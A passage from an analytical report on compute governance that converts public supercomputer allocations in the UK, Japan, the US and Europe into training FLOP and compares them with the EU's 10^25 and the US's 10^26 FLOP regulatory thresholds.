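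The larger calls cannot have changed the typical award much. If every successful project had received the minimum, the published budgets would have covered 240 projects (40 under Innovator, 40 under AI for Science and 160 under Open Access), fewer than the AIRR already had in January. The median award is therefore probably still 10,000 or 20,000 GPU-hours. On Isambard-AI, that is 1.4–2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.3% of the EU threshold.

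The number of projects is a misleading guide to where the compute goes, however, because a handful of awards near the ceiling can use more compute than hundreds of Gateway projects combined. Even if all 350 early projects had each received 10,000 GPU-hours, they would have used 3.5 million in total, less than half of the Open Access pool.

Projects used even less compute before Isambard-AI reached its full size. Almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU-hours between January and early June 2025, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*. The average was about 1,700 GPU-hours per project, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and together the projects used less than a single Innovator project could later request.

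The machines are now much busier. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation by London Economics, which counted 414 projects from 43 universities. The evaluators found that capacity had been sufficient during the period they studied but was already beginning to constrain demand as Sovereign AI and other new allocations started. Raising the maximum award for one project now means rejecting more of the others.

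### How long Isambard-AI would take

The hardware itself could train a model at the EU threshold. Using the reference conversion before rounding, 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, all of Isambard-AI performs

5,448 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP per hour.

At this rate, the machine would take about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Even if nobody else used it, it would perform only about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a full year. At 20% utilisation, the times double to 108 days and three years.

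The largest possible Open Access award would use the whole machine for less than 11 days. The entire Open Access pool would use it for 61 days, leaving the rest of the year for the other routes, Sovereign AI and maintenance. Dawn, a much smaller machine with 1,024 GPUs, would have needed between 11 and 20 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, depending on which peak speed is correct for its chips.

These limits could loosen as the AIRR grows. The government plans to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) puts the starting capacity at more than 5,500 GPUs. A system twenty times as fast as Isambard-AI is now would reach 10^25 FLOP in under three days and 10^26 in about four weeks. If the award ceiling also grew twentyfold, it would be 28 million GPU-hours, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold. However, the long queue is a reason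 to keep awards at their present size and support twenty times as many projects instead.

Rented computing may add capacity sooner. Sovereign AI expected £250 million of cloud credits to be available in late 2026, and the UK government added a cloud access call to its AIRR page in July. At the same illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy 125 million Hopper GPU-hours, or about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than Isambard-AI could perform in two and a half years, and a company that received 6% of the credits could train a model at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The size of individual cloud awards will therefore matter more for the comparison with that threshold than any limit on Isambard-AI.

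## Japan: ABCI 3.0

ABCI 3.0 sells computing time at a discount, while the other programs mostly give it away. Universities and companies buy points to spend on jobs, and can buy more as long as points are on sale. ABCI therefore has no award ceiling like those EuroHPC and UKRI publish, but it limits each job to 21,504 node-hours, or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run can use far more than that by stopping at the end of one job and resuming in the next, so a project is more likely to be limited by its supply of points than by the job limit.

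The Frontier AI Development Support Program, new in 2026, sets a minimum project size of about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and its advance notice gives no maximum. About 135 of ABCI's 766 nodes, running from July 2026 to March 2027, would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No project is publicly known to have received that many nodes.

### What a point buys

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese public research body, owns ABCI, and the company AIST Solutions sells time on it. Each project forms a user group, which buys points in units of 1,000. In fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025), a point cost 220 yen and an hour on a full node of eight H200 GPUs cost 7.5 points, according to an archived ABCI price list. One point therefore bought 8 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 1.07 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

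ABCI can change the price of a point every year, but the rate of 7.5 points per node-hour appears to have held in 2026. ABCI's *Job Execution* guide sets the rate for nodes reserved in advance at 1.5 times the ordinary rate. ABCI's *Advance Notice* for the Frontier program lists the normal price of a reserved node as 270 points a day, which equals 24 hours at 7.5 × 1.5 points.

ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use* rules offer these discounted rates to universities, public institutions and non-profits in Japan, and to companies whose project has public research funding. The work must involve advanced AI, and each group must submit an annual report on its results for publication. Small companies could once qualify on size alone, but ABCI removed that route in fiscal 2025 (*Changes to Application Requirements for Development Acceleration Use*, 2025). The change fits poorly with the plans of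 Takano and colleagues, who only a few months earlier had described support for AI startups as an important mission for ABCI 3.0. More than 60 discounted projects were active by May 2025, according to the OECD's *Policy Navigator*.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 6.6 million points, which would cost 1.4 billion yen (roughly $9 million) at the 2024 price. That is 4% of the initial 36 billion yen investment in ABCI 3.0. Few academic groups have that much to spend on one model, so cost alone would rule out most training runs near the threshold.

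### Limits on jobs and reservations

Most large jobs on ABCI are batch jobs, which wait in a queue until enough nodes are free. One batch job can use up to 128 nodes, a sixth of the machine, for up to 168 hours. Multiplying the two gives the limit of 21,504 node-hours:

21,504 × 8 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

A group can avoid the queue by reserving nodes up to 30 days ahead. Under normal rules, one reservation can cover up to 10,752 node-hours. On 28 October 2025, ABCI halved this limit to 5,376 because the machine was congested. It also cut the number of nodes that all groups together could reserve at once from 640 to 96. According to ABCI's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Number of Reservation Nodes*, the normal limits were to return when congestion eased, or on 30 March 2026 at the latest.

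The earlier, higher limits apparently did not return. In August 2026 the user guide still listed a maximum of 5,376 node-hours, and the limit for all groups together had fallen further, to 64 nodes. Since one group can reserve 32 nodes, two groups could take everything available. The 5,376 node-hour limit is therefore probably still the right one to use in December 2026.

| Limit | Example that reaches it | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^25 |
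|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch job | 128 nodes for 7 days | 172,032 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4% |
| Reservation, normal rules | 32 nodes for 14 days | 86,016 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
| Reservation, congestion rules | 32 nodes for 7 days | 43,008 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |

None of these limits caps the total compute used to train a model. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's parameters and the other values needed to resume training. When a job reaches its time limit, the team submits another that continues from the last checkpoint. This loses only the work done since that checkpoint and some startup time.

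A team could in principle reach 10^25 FLOP by running 41 batch jobs of the maximum size, one after another, over 41 weeks. ABCI's service for fiscal 2026 began on 30 April 2026, and points expire on 30 March 2027, which leaves a little under 48 weeks. The team could spend only about a day in the queue before each job, even if there were no downtime for maintenance.

Waits that short seem unlikely for a job that needs a sixth of such a busy machine. A sample status report in the user guide, dated 5 February 2026, shows no vacant nodes. A team can pay one and a half times the normal price for higher priority, but its job still has to wait for 128 nodes to become free.

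Takano and colleagues had planned to relax the limits on job size and reservation length on ABCI 3.0 so that it could support more demanding research. Congestion has instead led to tighter limits on reservations.

### How points limit a project

Points expire at the end of the fiscal year, so a group cannot normally save them up for a larger run. ABCI's November 2024 terms of use made exceptions for long outages and for multi-year contracts that give a group exclusive use of some nodes (ABCI, 2024). Revised terms took effect on 23 March 2026, so these exceptions may have changed (ABCI, 2026).

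Second, a group could hold at most 600,000 unspent points in fiscal 2024, equivalent to 640,000 GPU-hours or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A group can buy more points as it spends them, so this rule does not cap its total compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about eleven times the maximum balance.

ABCI introduced much tighter restrictions on 21 August 2025. ABCI (2025) explained that demand had far exceeded its projections, mainly because of public-sector use, and that groups might hold more points than the machine had capacity for. New groups could buy only 2,000 points, about 2,100 GPU-hours or 3 × 10^21 FLOP. This is less than a third of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a training run.

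Existing groups had to use more than half of their points before buying more. They could then buy 2,000 points, or more if the points already used would still be at least half of the total bought. In ABCI's example, a group that has bought 20,000 points and used 15,000 can buy another 10,000, because 15,000 is half of the new total of 30,000. ABCI had applied the same rule to additional points in the previous fiscal year (ABCI, 2024).

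A group that uses all its points can therefore double its total with each purchase. Starting from 2,000 points, it would pass the 6.6 million needed for 10^25 FLOP on the twelfth doubling. The rule sets no maximum, but it slows a project down, which matters a great deal when sales close early. ABCI confirmed that sales closed on 30 September in 2025, halfway through the fiscal year and 40 days after the restrictions began.

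Sales for fiscal 2026 reopened in May, when ABCI again limited the points per application. On 30 October 2026, ABCI announced that sales would end early for a second year. After sales close, a group that runs out of points has to wait for the next fiscal year or find compute elsewhere. When ABCI ran short in 2025, it referred users to Japanese commercial clouds.

Two medical-imaging projects at AIST, both led by Hirokazu Nosato, could not buy the extra ABCI points they needed in fiscal 2025, so neither ran the computing experiments it had planned. One was building general-purpose models to support diagnosis (reported in ABCI's *汎用・準汎用学習済み診断支援モデルの構築*) and the other a system for reading medical images (ABCI's *人工知能による医療画像診断支援システムの研究開発*). Two other user groups did run experiments with data that Nosato's groups had stored on ABCI, so a limit on one group's points need not stop the research if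 colleagues in another group still have some.

ABCI does not publish the size of a typical purchase, but when it announced the 2025 closure, it asked anyone considering a "large volume" of points, defined as 10,000 or more, to consult its staff first. Ten thousand points buy about 10,700 GPU-hours, or 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the size of a Gateway award on Isambard-AI. Most purchases are presumably smaller.

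### Programs for larger models in 2023 and 2024

Teams used earlier versions of ABCI to build Japanese language models such as PLaMo and Swallow. The ordinary job limits made large models difficult to train, so ABCI ran special programs that let selected teams reserve many nodes for weeks or months. Teams had to pay for these reservations, whereas ABCI had given out free points in an older competition, the Grand Challenge.

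In its 2023 program for language models, ABCI offered each team 30 to 80 nodes with eight A100s each, for up to 60 days. The maximum was 640 GPUs for 60 days, which is 921,600 GPU-hours or 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A100s are much slower than H200s, so this is less than twice what one maximum-size batch job on ABCI 3.0 can provide in a week.

In 2024 ABCI opened the program to other kinds of generative AI and extended the maximum duration to 140 days. It made all 120 of its A100 nodes available and accepted six projects, according to ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*.

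| Organisation | Project | Nodes | Days | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST | Japanese language model, by further training of an existing one | 36 | 140 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| NICT, a national communications research institute | Japanese training data and the best settings for using it | 32 | 100 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| ELYZA, a company | Japanese language model for practical use | 40 | 70 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
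| AIST | Model for Japanese speech | 20 | 70 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| AIST | Image generation | 40 | 21 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| RIKEN, a national research institute | Model for scientific research | 2 | 140 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The six projects together come to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 12% of the European threshold. The largest comes to 4% of the threshold. At least one project, NICT's, was a search for good data and settings, which normally means many smaller runs.

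AIST's language-model project would have needed about 726,000 points, even at the reduced rate for public institutions. A group could hold only 600,000 points that year, so ABCI must have either made an exception or let AIST reserve the nodes in stages. Either way, the limit did not stop a project that ABCI had chosen to support.

### The Frontier AI Development Support Program

ABCI 3.0 offers this kind of long reservation through its Frontier program, which is for developing models with advanced reasoning and general-purpose abilities and excludes short or experimental use. A project must qualify for the discounted rates, use at least 32 nodes, and run continuously for at least 90 days between 1 July 2026 and 30 March 2027. It pays 229.5 points per node per day, 15% less than for an ordinary reservation.

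At the reference conversion, one node performs 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day. The smallest permitted project would therefore provide

32 nodes × 90 days × 2.7 × 10^20 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP,

more than three times as much as the largest batch job. If it kept the same 32 nodes for the whole period, about 273 days, it would have 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly more than the highest ceiling in any AIRR call.

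| Nodes | Days | Points | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90 | 660,960 | 8 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 32 | 273 | 2.0 million | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| 135 | 273 | 8.5 million | 10^25 | 100% |
| 408 | 90 | 8.4 million | 10^25 | 100% |

The program's name could mislead readers who know the American laws, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The smallest Frontier project would get less than 1% of that compute. Even all 766 nodes of ABCI 3.0 together could not reach 10^26 FLOP within the program's nine months.

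ABCI 3.0 could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but how close a project could come depends on how many nodes ABCI would give it. The advance notice sets no maximum and left the application date open. There is some precedent for a large share, since ELYZA's 40 nodes in 2024 were a third of the A100 nodes on offer. By comparison, 135 nodes are 18% of ABCI 3.0.

Congestion makes an allocation of 135 nodes for nine months unlikely. Ordinary users can reserve only 64 nodes in total, and one project would hold more than twice as many while other groups could not buy points. The allocation would also cost about 1.9 billion yen at the 2024 price. Projects close to the 32-node minimum seem much more plausible.

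As of early December 2026, ABCI does not appear to have published a list of accepted projects or a maximum size. For this fiscal year, a 90-day project has to start by 31 December to finish by 30 March. A team that has not already bought its points has probably missed the first round, unless the program is exempt from the end of point sales.

### The capacity of the whole machine

If all 6,128 of ABCI's GPUs worked on one model, they would perform

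6,128 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP per hour.

They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 48 days and 10^26 in about 16 months. A full year would yield 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a training run that reaches the American threshold would have to continue into a second fiscal year. At 20% utilisation, these times would double to 96 days and 32 months.

Limits on power may keep the machine below these speeds. Takano and colleagues give the site's electrical capacity as 6 megawatts. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so the GPUs could draw 4.3 megawatts before counting the rest of each server, the storage and the cooling. ABCI has told Frontier applicants that it will not compensate them if it has to cap power to keep the machine stable. A cap slows the chips, so a project would get fewer FLOP from the same number of points.

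## Larger awards outside the standard AI calls

The public awards closest to 10^25 FLOP come mainly from general science programs, which mostly fund simulations in physics, chemistry and engineering. The largest award for AI went to AuroraGPT, an American project with 3 million node-hours on Aurora in 2026. At 40% utilisation, that would provide 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the EU threshold. But AuroraGPT divides its time among several models, and by August 2026 each had used less than 1% of that compute. Two physics projects also have awards of about 10^25 FLOP, but they do not train large AI models.

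In Europe, one access mode might allow an award of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a competition for a model with over 400 billion parameters offers a prize of roughly 10^25 FLOP.

### The ALCC limits on Frontier and Aurora

The US Department of Energy gives out time on its largest supercomputers through two main programs, both separate from NAIRR. The smaller, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), distributes 10% to 30% of the available time on each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

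ALCC has a firm award ceiling. A project may request at most 2 million node-hours on Frontier and 2 million on Aurora, and the DOE Office of Science rejects larger requests without review. Frontier has four MI250X GPUs per node, so its maximum converts to

2,000,000 × 4 × 5.5 × 10^17 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 44% of the EU threshold. Aurora has six Intel GPUs per node. With the 458 teraFLOP/s peak of the chips as Argonne has configured them, its maximum converts to

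2,000,000 × 6 × 6.6 × 10^17 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using Intel's nominal peak of 839 teraFLOP/s would raise the Aurora figure to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold. The lower figure, which falls below the threshold, is more realistic for the reasons given earlier.

The Frontier ceiling was much higher in 2024, when the DOE Office of Science let a project request up to a quarter of the time available on a machine. On Frontier that was 5.5 million node-hours, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a single ALCC award could in principle have covered a training run above the EU threshold. On Aurora, which had less time available, the limit was 1.38 million node-hours. The limits are now 10% of the ALCC pool on Frontier and 12.5% on Aurora.

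ALCC has 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, together about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is just over the American threshold of 10^26. The ceiling on individual awards keeps any one project far below that.

### What training on Aurora achieves

A team with 2 million node-hours on Aurora would have to sustain about 231 teraFLOP/s on every GPU to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is half the configured peak and 55% of the speed Allen and colleagues measured for plain matrix multiplication.

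Recent language-model training on Aurora has been less efficient. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, reports utilisation of about 17–22% for AuroraGPT's 20-billion-parameter model and 9–12% for its 2-billion-parameter model, but does not specify which peak these percentages refer to. At the larger model's utilisation, an ALCC project would get 3.4 to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP if they refer to the configured peak, or 6.2 to 8 × 10^24 if they refer to Intel's nominal peak. The maximum award falls short of 10^25 in both cases.

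Spreading a model over many nodes is a smaller problem. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 220-billion-parameter model on 32 to 1,024 nodes. On 1,024 nodes, each GPU delivered about 90% of the throughput it had on 32. A project could use 2 million node-hours in 81 days by running on 1,024 nodes.

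Larger jobs can waste computation in a way that utilisation does not measure. Teams usually spread training over more nodes by processing more text before each update to the model. Up to a point, doubling this batch halves the number of updates needed. Beyond that point, the extra text brings little benefit and training can become unstable. Foreman notes that large allocations at Argonne favour jobs of around 2,000 nodes, which can push the batch past that point. The additional arithmetic would still count towards a legal threshold, although the model would learn less from it.

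Vooturi and colleagues also trained their models with far less compute than the ALCC ceiling would allow. Their two longest runs each trained a model with 1.3 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP per model. Their 220-billion-parameter model activates 10 billion parameters per token, but they stopped training it at 100 billion tokens because they only wanted to show that the software could handle a model of that size. That run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than either of the longer runs.

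### INCITE's largest awards

The department's larger program is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which distributes 60% of the time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris. Polaris is an older machine at Argonne with four A100s per node. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply. For 2026, they submitted 143 proposals requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects received awards (OLCF (2026)). Panels of scientists assess the proposals over four months, and each computing centre checks whether the team's software is ready for its machine.

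ALCF, the Argonne computing facility that runs Aurora, says a typical INCITE award is 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on Aurora or Frontier. That is 1.1–2.2 × 10^24 FLOP on Frontier and 2–4 × 10^24 FLOP on Aurora. A typical award therefore exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a training run.

Some awards are much larger. The table below converts several from the INCITE (2026) project summaries to FLOP, including the largest award on each of the two big machines.

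| Project | Node-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | 3 million Aurora, 75,000 Polaris | 1.2 × 10^25 | Training language models for science |
| Core-collapse supernovae | 2.45 million Aurora, 400,000 Polaris | 1.0 × 10^25 | Simulation |
| Quark and lepton physics | 2 million Aurora, 1 million Frontier | 1.0 × 10^25 | Simulation |
| Nuclear structure | 1.2 million Aurora, 1 million Frontier, 200,000 Polaris | 7.3 × 10^24 | Simulation |
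| Foundation models for materials | 1 million Aurora | 4.0 × 10^24 | Training models on several kinds of materials data |
| Bio-inspired micromachines | 1.4 million Frontier | 3.1 × 10^24 | Simulation |
| Medical records of US veterans | 700,000 Frontier, 100,000 Aurora | 1.9 × 10^24 | Training a 100-billion-parameter language model |
| Biological networks | 750,000 Frontier | 1.7 × 10^24 | Further training of a 400-billion-parameter language model |

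INCITE awards can evidently exceed the ALCC ceiling. AuroraGPT's award is one and a half times the most an ALCC project could request on Aurora, and almost four times the 770,000 node-hours that Argonne National Laboratory listed for the same project in 2025.

### How AuroraGPT uses its time

AuroraGPT aims to build a series of models, each larger or trained on more data than the last, with sizes from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. Its plan for each model is about 2 trillion tokens, according to ALCF's *AuroraGPT*. A standard model with 400 billion parameters would then need

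6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

about half the EU threshold. At 20% of the configured peak, the 2026 award provides 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so this one model would use most of it.

The project has trained models on more than 2 trillion tokens. Its longest run, which Foreman describes, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens. The standard target for the newer runs seems to be about 4.7 trillion. At that length, a 400-billion-parameter model would need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The team would have to give nearly the whole award to that model and roughly double its measured efficiency, unless Foreman's percentages refer to the nominal peak.

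As of August 2026, the project was well short of that scale. The completed 2-billion-parameter run had used about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The most advanced of the 20-billion-parameter runs had processed 605 billion tokens, using 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and would need 5.6 × 10^23 to finish. Training of an 80-billion-parameter model failed within the first 14 steps with each of three optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters). One of these attempts used about 6,100 node-hours.

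The main runs that Foreman lists together total about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the 2026 award's theoretical value, and some may have started under the previous award. Although the 2026 award nominally exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the models produced so far used about a hundred times less training compute than that.

### Why award size does not identify a frontier run

Most INCITE projects run simulations. The supernova team calculates how the cores of massive stars collapse and explode, and the quark and lepton team computes properties of particles to compare with accelerator experiments. Judging by the project summaries, only about ten of the 75 projects mainly train a large AI model.

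For the other awards, the conversion used here estimates how many operations the same hardware could have done if the team had trained a model on it. The simulations usually perform far fewer, because many of them need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from building up. Allen and colleagues measured about 29 teraFLOP/s per Aurora GPU in 64-bit arithmetic and 420 in 16-bit. If the supernova team ran continuously at the 64-bit speed throughout its Aurora award, it would perform about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. None of these operations would count towards a training threshold, because no model is being trained.

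A few projects combine simulation with AI training. One, awarded 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, will run quantum simulations of RNA and metal ions, then use the results to train FeNNix-Bio, a model that predicts how molecules behave. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards a model's total, so compute spent on simulation can in principle count too. The thresholds would still not apply to FeNNix-Bio, because a model of molecular forces is not a general-purpose model.

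If an authority looked for frontier training by listing the largest public awards, it would therefore find mostly physics projects. It would also need to know what software each project runs, at what precision, and whether one model uses most of the awarded computing time. The software, at least, is easy to check in public programs, because they publish project summaries and review the code before granting access.

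### EuroHPC's two modes for large science projects

EuroHPC's counterparts to ALCC and INCITE are Regular Access and Extreme Scale Access, which both give projects twelve months to use their time. The Regular Access range goes up to 1.8 million node-hours, according to the presentation by the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC. That figure must refer to machines without GPUs, or to several machines combined, because the largest GPU pool the presentation lists for Regular Access is JUPITER's, at 527,040 node-hours (exactly 1% of 6,000 nodes over a 366-day year).

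The limit for one project on JUPITER is 220,000 node-hours, or about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. That is two and a half times the largest AI for Science award but an eighth of the EU threshold. It is unclear whether Regular Access still covers JUPITER, because LUMI's 2026 list includes seven older supercomputers but not JUPITER. The most compute one project can get on those seven is 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, from 100,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5.

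Extreme Scale Access is for projects that can show they need and can use exceptionally large amounts of computing time. The Czech presentation gives a range of 100,000 to 3 million node-hours. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* lists LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER as the systems covered by the call, but neither source specifies which of them the 3 million figure applies to.

| Machine | FLOP for 3 million node-hours | Share of the GPU partition's year |
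|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6% |
| MareNostrum 5 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 31% |
| LUMI | 6.6 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Leonardo | 5.4 × 10^24 | 10% |

An award of 3 million node-hours is implausible on MareNostrum 5's GPUs, because it would take most of EuroHPC's time there. On JUPITER it would take about a ninth of EuroHPC's share, assuming that share is half of the machine's time. That is large but conceivable for a mode with this name, and it would provide enough compute to exceed the EU threshold even at 25% utilisation.

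The Regular Access figures are a reason for caution, though, because the top of the advertised range is eight times the actual limit on JUPITER. If the 3 million also refers to ordinary processors (MareNostrum 5 and LUMI both have large partitions without GPUs), the limit on JUPITER could be well below 10^25 FLOP. EuroHPC's ceiling for JUPITER is therefore the most important missing number in the European comparison.

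Before any ceiling is published, the awards may show how large an allocation can be. The last deadline for 2026 was 19 October, and IT4Innovations allows six months for a decision, so the results are due by spring 2027.

### The Gauss AI Compute Competition

Germany controls part of JUPITER's time and reserved some of it for AI. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which represents the country's three national computing centres, announced a competition for about 15 million GPU-hours from the start of the machine's operation (Scientific Computing World's *GCS calls for "Gauss AI compute competition"*). German universities and research institutes could apply, as could public bodies. Companies could take part with a German research partner. The aim was to train new foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

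The whole amount converts to

15,000,000 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which would take all of JUPITER about 26 days. This is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one, but the winners share it. A project would need about 7 million GPU-hours, nearly half of the total, to train a model at 10^25 FLOP. Three equal winners would get 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP each, and ten would get 2.1 × 10^24.

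The announcement sets no maximum for one project, so the rules allowed an award above the threshold. But it emphasises applicants who are new to supercomputing as well as experienced ones, which suggests that the organisers wanted to support several teams and that such a large award was unlikely.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. Applicants had to have already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and had to propose one with at least 400 billion. A company had to lead each consortium. The single winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for a year, according to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*.

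An earlier competition gave each winner less compute. According to LUMI, four start-ups shared 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo in 2024. If these were GPU-hours, they amount to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 10^24 per start-up.

The European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*). EUROPA plans to build an openly available model that covers all 24 official EU languages, and the Commission expects the model to perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

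The size of the prize depends on whether the 2.5% applies to the machines' total capacity or only to the share EuroHPC manages. At 40% utilisation, the GPUs of JUPITER, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo could together perform about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and the smaller machines add little. Taking 2.5% of that total gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold. EuroHPC manages only part of each machine's time, from 35% on the smaller systems to 50% on the larger systems of the generation before JUPITER (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). If the prize is 2.5% of EuroHPC's share, taken as half of the total, it comes to about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are maximums, because the rules set the prize at "up to" 2.5%.

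Whether the model itself would pass 10^25 FLOP depends on how many parameters it activates per token and how many tokens it is trained on. The requirement of 400 billion parameters doesn't determine either number. The organisers encouraged mixture-of-experts designs (EuroHPC JU (2026)), so the active number could be far below 400 billion. The table estimates training compute for four possible designs as 6 × active parameters × tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is roughly what Epoch AI's compute estimate implies for Llama 3.1-405B.

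| Active parameters, of 400 billion | FLOP with 5 trillion tokens | FLOP with 15 trillion tokens | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion, the same proportion as Vooturi and colleagues' largest model | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 93 trillion |
| 40 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 42 trillion |
| 100 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 17 trillion |
| 400 billion (no mixture of experts) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4.2 trillion |

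A model that used all its parameters for every token would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after training on 4.2 trillion tokens, and its provider would then have the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. By the larger estimate, the prize would provide just about enough compute for that, but not for training on 15 trillion tokens, which would take more than three times as much.

A mixture-of-experts model is much more likely, given the organisers' preference and the limited compute. Training EUROPA with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take a little over a third of 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, close to what the Italian EngGPT2 team averaged in its main training phase, the prize would provide between 2.9 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be enough to train such a model unless the prize is near the lower end of that range.

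## Models trained on public supercomputers

The largest well-documented training run on a public supercomputer produced Apertus 70B, a Swiss language model. The run used 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Other public models, including those released in 2026, are much smaller. In the three cases with enough published detail to compare, the award was three or four times the compute used to train its largest model.

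### Apertus on Alps

Alps belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and has 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* gives Alps's 16-bit peak as 10,644 petaFLOP/s, or 990 teraFLOP/s per chip, which matches the reference conversion.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a standard model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU-hours. Counting from the model gives

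6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting from the hardware at 40% utilisation gives

6,000,000 × 1.42 × 10^18 ≈ 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developers' own figure, 6.74 × 10^24, comes from a script that adds up the operations in each part of the model. It is 7% higher than the first estimate, mostly because it includes attention. The hardware estimate is 26% too high because the run did not reach 40% utilisation. Its actual utilisation was

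6.74 × 10^24 ÷ (6,000,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 32%.

The measured speed supports this. In the team's run on 4,096 GPUs, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, which works out to 325 teraFLOP/s, or 33% of its peak.

The team would have crossed 10^25 FLOP if it had trained the same model on about 22 trillion tokens. The team's compute figure covers only pretraining, while the legal total also includes the later stages, in which the team taught the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions. Those stages are very unlikely to have used the additional 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as pretraining, needed to cross the threshold.

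The team originally planned a main training phase of 9 trillion tokens but extended it during the run. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that CSCS could also move nodes from other services to speed up training before the release deadline. A team with a fixed award from a standard AI call has neither option. Even so, 6 million GPU-hours is only about 6% of what Alps can supply in a year.

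### Failures, tests and data work

The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime, loading the model and the slow early weeks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run on 4,096 GPUs, with the software already working, would realistically take about 90 days including overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Training at a constant 723 tokens per second per GPU would take 5.8 million, so overheads would account for about a third of the time.

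Utilisation over the whole 90 days would be 21%. A team training at this rate would need about 13 million Hopper GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 7 million at the reference conversion.

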